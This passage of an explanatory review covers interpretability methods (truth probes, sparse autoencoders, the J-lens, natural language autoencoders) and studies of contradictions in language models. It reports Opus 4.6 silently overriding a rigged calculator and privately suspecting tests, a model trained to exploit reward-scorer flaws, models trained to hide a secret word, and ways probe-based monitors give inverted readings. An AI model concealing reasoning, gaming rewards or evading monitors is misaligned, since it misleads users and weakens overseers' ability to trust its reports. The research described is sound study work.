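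In the first test, a user tells the model that today is opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Two examples follow. On held-out generic questions, the margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. This suggests that the direction encoded which answer was appropriate rather than which was factual. In ordinary use, the appropriate answer is also the factual one, because developers train assistants to answer truthfully.

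Lampinen and colleagues therefore added questions from opposite day, labelled according to the facts, to the probe's training data to find a direction that didn't depend on the instruction. They used this more robust direction in their main experiments, where they replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published discussion of whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

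The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative in both cases. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct on opposite day | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
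| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result matters more, because it is debatable which answers about machine consciousness are factual. The flip also occurred when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself, so it wasn't a side effect of replaying another model's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin substantially back towards the facts, but it remained negative.

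Fiction had a weaker effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of facts about the sun hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed its representations somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. False material in the context is therefore not enough to produce the full effect. It seems to matter that the model has apparently made the claims itself.

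The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. The researchers also tried CCS, keeping the 70 of 100 runs that classified generic questions well without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of those runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

The study covers only a few conversations. It also measured the activations after the answer had appeared in the text, so it doesn't establish that the activations cause the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that made it more likely to say "yes" when there was no conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no", but in the consciousness conversation the effect did not reverse.

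### Truth, role or plausibility

These results suggest that the direction tracks what the model's current role would assert, but an experiment with historical characters seems to contradict this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a substance called the ether carries light. They scored how the model represented each claim on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. Training the model on in-character answers raised the score of false claims the character would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true claims from the same era scored 0.86. Instructing the model to play the character also had little effect on its representation of truth.

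The trained model's behaviour matched the reading. When a user asked whether it was sure of such a false claim, it defended the claim only 14.2% of the time. By contrast, training on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, and it raised the reading for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. That model defended 56% of its false claims. So the reading can stay near the facts while a model plays a role, and it can move when training changes the model more deeply.

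Several differences might explain why Lampinen and colleagues found a flip and Sturgeon and colleagues did not. Gemma had been through a long conversation, while Llama mostly had a description of its character. Sturgeon and colleagues also put the statements in the user's message, though they got similar results with the statements in the model's reply. A model may also have a firmer representation of physics than of chakras or its own consciousness.

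The choice of probe matters too. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models that played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. But a probe could then succeed by recognising the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after that instruction, and they constructed three further tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

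- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds a false answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays somebody who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every false answer above every true one.

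| What the probe learned from | Both answers in character | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
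| The researchers' new mixture | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Some probes pass the likelihood test perfectly, so plausibility can't be the whole explanation. Not every probe follows the character's beliefs, either. Compliance is the most serious problem, because these four existing probes all rank a wrong answer in the right brackets above a correct answer in the wrong ones. They seem to track whether an answer is one the model should give, much as Gemma's direction did before Lampinen and colleagues corrected for opposite day.

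The new probe learned from plain and negated statements, and from questions where the instructions called for a false answer but the labels followed the facts. Its success shows that Llama's activations contain a signal that tracks the facts even when the instructions conflict with them. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges. Lampinen and colleagues had used much the same remedy, and their direction still flipped in longer conversations. Other properties probably confound probes too. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers were in character.

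To separate these interpretations, an experimenter could use the new probe on long conversations and independently vary whether a claim is true, whether the model's current role would assert it, and how much probability the model assigns to it. A truth signal should change only with whether the claim is true. The experimenter should also move the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the model's later conclusions change accordingly, because the model might not use the signal even if it tracks truth.

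### Using a fixed probe as a monitor

Lampinen and colleagues' results show that a truth probe might classify every general question correctly while giving inverted readings for the topic under discussion. Suppose a clinic fits a probe once, on general medical facts, and uses it to raise an alarm whenever its assistant makes a false statement. If the clinic tested the probe during a conversation by inserting general questions with known answers, it might not detect this failure. The test questions would have to concern the topic under discussion, and the clinic would need to know their answers already.

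The clinic should also retest the probe after any further training of the model. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment with bad medical advice, the truth direction rotated considerably, although the original probe still detected the change in how the model represented false claims.

An observer could also take each claim out of the conversation and probe its truth in an empty prompt, where probes have worked best. This would work for "amoxicillin is a type of penicillin", which is true in any context. It wouldn't work for "R is allergic to penicillin", because the model would have no basis for judging the claim without the letter and the skin test. The probe would still return a number, with no indication that the evidence was missing. To learn what a model has taken into account, an observer needs a method that reads more from an activation than its position on one line.

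## Translating internal activity into words

A probe detects only the property its designer chose. A clinic using a probe for allergies would not learn that the model had represented R as a child, or the letter as possibly forged. Several newer methods turn an activation into words without anyone choosing a property beforehand.

### Features and circuits

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from such a dictionary. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and for each activation h the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ(h), which cannot be negative. It then rebuilds the activation as

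ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

where b is a constant. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ(h)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to read the passages where a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common.

An attribution graph links the features active on a particular prompt and estimates how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They took the features from a network that imitates the model's MLPs and is closely related to a sparse autoencoder. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to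 raise the score of "Austin". A weaker link ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a two-step inference and a word association. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Small groups of ordinary MLP neurons can also encode the step from a city to its state, and steering them changes the answer.

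The researchers found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and other results from 2025 cast doubt on the dictionaries themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes built on dictionary features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, including under conditions where a good dictionary should help, such as few or unreliable labels. The dictionary-based probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters and found that the features scored about as interpretable in automated tests as those from trained networks. An untrained network's activity still depends on which word it is reading, so a dictionary can find features for particular words in it. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence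 that the model has learned a concept. This objection doesn't undermine the Dallas experiment, because its conclusion rests on the effects of changing the features rather than on how sensible their labels look.

### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, puts an activation into words using the model's own vocabulary. It takes the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to score every token after the last layer, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. This works poorly if earlier layers represent things along different directions than the last layer does.

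Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for that difference. Suppose we change the activation slightly at layer ℓ and position t. The change carries through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each entry of the final activation changes for a small change in each entry of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, then apply the unembedding matrix:

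J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting these probabilities lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging matters because an activation may promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt, and the average keeps only the general tendency. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the J-lens would be the logit lens.

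Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than entries in an activation, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to combinations of a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such combination, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Readings make sense mainly in the middle of the network. They are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just give the next token.

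### What a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens reading just before the model gave it as the answer. When they replaced the activation's component along the soccer vector with one along the rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether the rest of the activation could have the same effect. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component held a median of only 6 to 7% of the resulting vector's variance. They repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same size:

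| What the researchers swapped | Target reached the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero. The direction of this result is unsurprising, since J-lens vectors are defined as the ones that make a model say particular words. The more informative finding is that the remainder, with over 90% of the variance, contributed almost nothing to the report. An ordinary probe for the concept could score well by detecting that remainder, yet be of little use for predicting what the model would say.

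Concept-injection experiments test whether a model can report on its own activations. The experimenter adds the direction for a concept to the model's activations, tells the model that somebody may have planted a thought, and asks what it notices. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Gurnee and colleagues started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. They injected single J-lens vectors while the model read the user's message, and it named the right concept in most trials. After an injection of "lightning", the model did not mention lightning before the point where it had to name the thought, so the vector had not simply made the word more likely everywhere.

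Without any injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", and that word was already in the J-lens reading of the user's message. So a report can reflect something in the activations and still be wrong about how that content got there. Reports also leave out a great deal. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier research at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used.

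### Reasoning without writing

The J-lens is more informative about meaning when the word it detects appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens reading in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider vector for the ant vector, the answer became "6". They tested 50 such two-step questions, each time swapping the unstated intermediate concept for a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

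Swapping the vector for the intermediate step, such as "spider", took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the swap doesn't bypass the inference. If it worked only because the spider vector contained a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step in different ways. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space component of these directions gave the predicted answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, gave it 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers kept the concept out of the J-space.

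A model can use the same vector for several inferences. Replacing the vector for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer became the model's top-ranked answer 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. This is evidence that the model has reusable parts like those of a logical form, although the swap failed about half the time even at double strength.

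Other uses of the same information do not depend on the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the vector for Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In a similar test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while the J-lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the model was asked for the length of a line, and changing them changed its answer but never the line breaks.

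### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the model was about to output, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning and not its choice of the next word. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Performance hardly dropped on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage. On analogies, summaries, translation and trivia questions, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Global workspace*, a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive, which doesn't fit the trivia result well. Perhaps the model could still recognise a fact among several options when it could no longer produce it unaided.

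On ordinary text, the model usually predicted much the same next word as before. When its prediction changed, the original prediction had often depended on something the text only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. The model then wrote a fluent continuation that would have suited a more typical text. An assistant in this condition might write R a treatment plan for a throat infection that would be sensible for somebody with no allergy.

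Pattern completion is a poor description of how these models answer questions with an unspoken step. They represent the step, and changing that representation changes the answer predictably. Fluency is no evidence that a model is using such a representation, since the ablations show that models still write fluently without it. Even then, they do more than complete patterns. To continue in Spanish after the swap, the model must still have registered the language somewhere, and to break lines correctly it needs some record of their length. The ablation separates representations that the model can readily put into words from everything else it computes. Some of the rest may be word association, but some consists of representations that the J-lens doesn't read.

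A training experiment gives further evidence that models use what they are disposed to say. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, on summarising work that included a fabricated software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing the J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, of deception in professional roles, removing directions of this kind undid only part of the improvement.

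### Limits and replications

The J-lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without their relations. If "penicillin" and "allergy" appeared beside the names of two patients, an observer couldn't tell which patient had the allergy, even though the model may have linked the allergy to the right patient. Gurnee and colleagues add that some readings make no sense to people, and that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space. They do not consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

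*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases. It also tests whether the ranking of candidate phrases depends on the model's state, by keeping the candidates fixed and swapping in a different activation. If the ranking doesn't change, it reflects only the candidates.

J-lens readings also don't reliably show which words the model has read. While Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, the readings at any comma included only about six of the words it had already read. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the readings after the first few words, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. The model seems to have been representing the category. A word in a reading may therefore not have been in the document, and attention could still retrieve a fact that is missing from the reading.

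The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels with the J-space but asked for evidence that content either enters it fully or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activation settled near one country or the other. This settling matters more for reliability than the comparison with brains does, because a reading from a later layer may show no trace of an ambiguity that the model has already resolved.

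Hoel is more critical. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he objects that Gurnee and colleagues drop most requirements for a workspace other than those that go along with reportability. He also points out that, by their own account, the logit lens already captures much of the structure they describe. Both objections have force, but they concern the theory and the novelty of the method, and the swaps would show the same thing about the model's reasoning whether or not the structure is called a workspace.

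Nanda, who had earlier found the linear board representation in Othello-GPT, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for a commentary that Anthropic invited. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space picks out something significant, but that it is easy to read too much into interpretations made after seeing the results. *JLence* is an independent implementation for small Qwen and Gemma models. Its Jacobians match the measured effects of small changes to within about 2%, which confirms the calculation but not the larger claims about reasoning.

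*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested. The experimenter fitted the J-lens on only 30 text sequences, then on 150, and GPT-2, a 2019 model, is far smaller than Claude. The result suggests that the method may not work on every model, but it doesn't refute the findings on Claude. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size.

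### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences, so they can express that R, and not the other patient, has the allergy. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the pair minimise

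L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

where z is the verbalizer's description of h, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by comparing its attempts with the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of |h − h̄|²

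Always guessing the average activation h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point in the text. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

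Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether the descriptions also become more informative during training. One tested whether a reader could work out a user's occupation from the description when the conversation only hinted at it. Scores improved on all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only a little, so the two copies were probably not communicating in a hidden code.

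Editing a description can change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the poem then ended in "mouse" or "house". In another test, a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after random changes. This test is better evidence than the poem because the edit did not contain the new answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public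 interface.

### What audits found

Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Long before the answer began, the descriptions included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

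In another case, a rigged calculator gave the model 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The reported number was right, but a user would have believed it came from the calculator.

The descriptions also contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rates changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. The rates don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

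A harder audit used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Auditing agents using the autoencoder could identify this root cause of the model's odd habits without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help them, as it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

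### Invented detail

Descriptions often contain false claims. For example, the verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as citing a particular chronicle that it did not cite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. In R's case, an observer could put some trust in a description's mention of a drug allergy, but much less in an added detail such as a rash in 2019.

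These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Observers most want to know what the model suspects or intends, but no document can confirm claims about that. A good reconstruction score doesn't confirm them either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares vectors, not claims. If the verbalizer always wrote "sulfonamide" for penicillin and the reconstructor always turned it back into penicillin, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Translating the description into French would not reveal the error.

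*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) draws a similar distinction from an experiment by Chalnev, who independently invented a closely related method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation almost uniquely and still be worse than a probe for determining a particular property. For a known question, such as whether R has an allergy, a probe may remain the better tool. It also takes far less compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation.

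### More than the text?

A description might be accurate and still add nothing to the document the model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), by Millicent Li and colleagues, examined this problem in earlier verbalization methods. It found that a system could do well on the usual tests using only the input, without access to the activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information from the verbalizer rather than from the model under study.

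Natural language autoencoders are open to the same doubts. They begin by learning to summarise text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests. The audit of the chocolate-loving model is a stronger test because the prompts did not mention the Oxford study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its own parameters also held information about the study. When its description named the study, the information could have come from the activation, the verbalizer's parameters, or both. The source may not matter to an auditor looking for the root cause, but it matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment.

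Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, which should remove much of what both models represent about the text. For most of the concealing models, the autoencoder's description of the difference contained the secret word. Further training on such differences improved the results, even for models left out of that training.

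*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing for knowledge that a model can't or won't state. One task is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The task suits that purpose, but the essays contain clues to the writer's language. To show that a description of the model's internal activity reveals more than the text, an experimenter would have to compare it with a reader's guess from the essay alone.

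### Checking a reading

Suppose a description taken from the end of R's treatment plan contains the claim that the model regards her allergy as disproved. The observer can first compare the description's other claims with the letter and the test result, and look for the same claim at neighbouring tokens. The observer should also give the documents to a second model that has no access to the activations. If the second model guesses that any reader would consider the allergy disproved, the description may be no more than the same guess.

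Next, the observer can replace the activation with one from a run without the skin test. The claim should then disappear from the description. If it remains, the verbalizer is probably inferring it from what medical letters usually contain. Finally, the observer can edit the claim so that R is still allergic, pass the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the outputs to the model's activation while it writes the plan. If the model relies on the information in the description, it should now avoid penicillin for R but not for other patients, and a random change of the same size should not have this effect. If the edit has no effect, the relevant information may be in another layer or at another token, and an attribution graph could help to find it.

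A reading describes the model's internal activity at only one position in the text, even if it passes every check. The letter and the skin test may be pages apart, and the readings at both could be accurate even if the model never compared the letter with the test.

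## Contradictions

A model's input can contain contradictions. The letter and the skin test in R's file contradict each other, and a model that reads both may write its plan without detecting the conflict. A model can also contradict itself within a single answer, for example by advising R to avoid every penicillin and then prescribing amoxicillin. It can also give contradictory answers to related questions, so that one nurse might get the answer that R has a drug allergy and another, in a separate conversation, that she has none.

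To detect contradictory premises, a model has to compare two claims in the prompt. In separate conversations it doesn't have access to its earlier answer, so its answers will agree reliably only if it uses the same information in the same way each time. A document can also contradict what a model learned in training, but then the main question is which source the model follows.

### Noticing contradictory premises

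In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models the distances and directions between invented places. In one experiment, these statements could not all be true. The models had to work out where one place lay relative to another, and the prompt told them to answer "INCONSISTENT" if they found a contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 cases, while o4-mini, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, did so in 99%.

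To detect this kind of contradiction, a model has to follow two routes between the same places and determine that they lead to different positions. Lin and colleagues also tested the models on a consistent map described in the same way. The error rates below are averages over the east-west and north-south directions.

| Model | Contradictions flagged | Errors on a consistent map |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 2% |
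| o1-mini | 91% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 77% |

The models that flagged the most contradictions were also the ones that could work out positions on a consistent map. GPT-4o may have missed the contradictions because it couldn't work out the positions. The match is imperfect, though. Some models had error rates above 50%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they systematically reversed the directions. A model that does this could still notice a contradiction. The flagging rates also cover only contradictory maps, so a model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%.

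*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on contradictions that are much easier to find. Each prompt gave rules about meaningless names, in the form "if X0 then X1", "if X1 then X2" and so on up to X5. It also stated that X0 is true and X2 is false, then asked whether X5 is true. X0 and the first two rules imply that X2 is true, which contradicts the prompt. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. Separate tests without a contradiction varied the length of the chain and the number of irrelevant rules, each up to 128.

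The seven instruction-tuned models, which the researchers expected to give short, direct answers, all followed a chain of 128 steps without error. On the contradictory premises, the five small ones scored zero, and the two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, gave one correct answer between them in 640 trials. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%, well below the researchers' 95% threshold for reliability. Four of the small reasoning models did 25 to 35 points better when the contradictory premise came after the chain than when it came before, but two of the larger ones did better when it came first.

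The scores of zero probably exaggerate the problem. In the tests without a contradiction, the correct answer was always "True". A program that printed "True" every time would have scored 100% on those tests and 0% on this one, the same scores as Gemma 3 27B. The prompt also instructed the models to rely only on the rules, and didn't specify what to answer if the premises conflicted. "True" is a defensible answer, since the rules do lead to X5, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. Islam and colleagues accept that an answer may reflect how a model understood the labels as well as whether it detected the contradiction.

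But models can miss many contradictions even when explicitly told to report them. Both studies tested the same two small models, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model. The one based on Llama flagged 31% of the contradictions on Lin and colleagues' maps, where the prompt asked for them, and 72.5% in Islam and colleagues' chains, where it didn't. The one based on Qwen flagged 41% and 62.5%. The studies differ in other ways, but for these models the difficulty of finding the contradiction seems to have mattered more than the instruction.

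This also suggests why reasoning models do better. Once a model has written that X2 is true, attention can compare that claim with the premise that X2 is false. Islam and colleagues' instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, so they had to do most of this work inside the network. But more room to write does not guarantee success, since a version of Gemma 4 12B with a limit of 6,144 tokens scored only 7.5%. It may have missed the contradiction, or it may have noticed it and answered "True" anyway. Islam and colleagues leave the analysis of the models' written reasoning to future work.

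These scores are a poor guide to the strongest current assistants, because the tests included no closed models and none with more than 27 billion parameters. In 2025, o4-mini could already find a harder contradiction almost every time when the prompt told it to look for one. It is less clear how often a strong model would point out a contradiction in a real patient's long file without being asked.

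### Answers that disagree with each other

Lin and colleagues also asked models about the same set of things one pair at a time, for example which of two historical figures was born first. If a model puts A before B and B before C but C before A, at least one answer must be wrong. To measure this, the researchers arranged the items in an order that roughly fitted the model's answers and counted the answers that went against it:

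inconsistency = answers against the order / (N(N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of items. The score doesn't depend on the true dates, so a model that got every date wrong could still be perfectly consistent.

On the release dates of books, films and other works, GPT-4o scored 4.2% and o4-mini 14.7%. The model that was almost perfect at spotting contradictions in a prompt was the more inconsistent of the two across separate questions. The models did worst on figures from earlier centuries and better on recent ones, which suggests that ignorance causes part of the inconsistency. A model that doesn't know two dates has to guess, and separate guesses can conflict.

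Missing knowledge can't fully explain the contradictions. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the positions of 20 American cities until it could recall them all correctly. Its inconsistency score on questions about which city lay further east or north was still 33%, about three points higher than before the training. Many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, so a model can recall where two cities are and still compare their positions wrongly.

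Contradictions within one answer can arise in a similar way. When asked how A related to B, a model would sometimes correctly work out how B related to A, then give that as its final answer without reversing it, so the answer contradicted the reasoning. In a family-tree task, DeepSeek-R1 inferred in one answer that a person called E was somebody's great-grandfather and in another that E was somebody's grandmother.

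Contradictions are harder to define when the questions are moral. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario, they wrote three questions reflecting each of three ethical theories and put them to three small models. They then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission, and checked pairs of answers for conflicts.

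Their headline inconsistency rate of "up to 78%" comes from seven of nine pairs of answers to questions about the mother with dementia that were framed in terms of duty. Across all four scenarios, they found conflicts in nine of 36 pairs for questions about duty and seven of 36 for questions about overall benefit.

Even these counts seem too high. One question about the mother described lying to her as a breach of duty, while another described telling her the truth as rigid rule-following. Llama 3.1 8B answered both times that the situation was complex, but in one case it said the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and in the other on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency because the two formulas did not fully align, but a doctor could give both answers without contradicting herself. The library scenario is a better example of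 a contradiction. The same model answered that directing money to small rural branches was morally correct, but when the question stressed total library use, it answered that favouring the busiest branches could be justified. Even these answers conflict only if "morally correct" means "obligatory". Overall, the study is better evidence that a model's emphasis shifts with the framing of a question than that its moral judgements contradict each other.

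### Inconsistency in the activations

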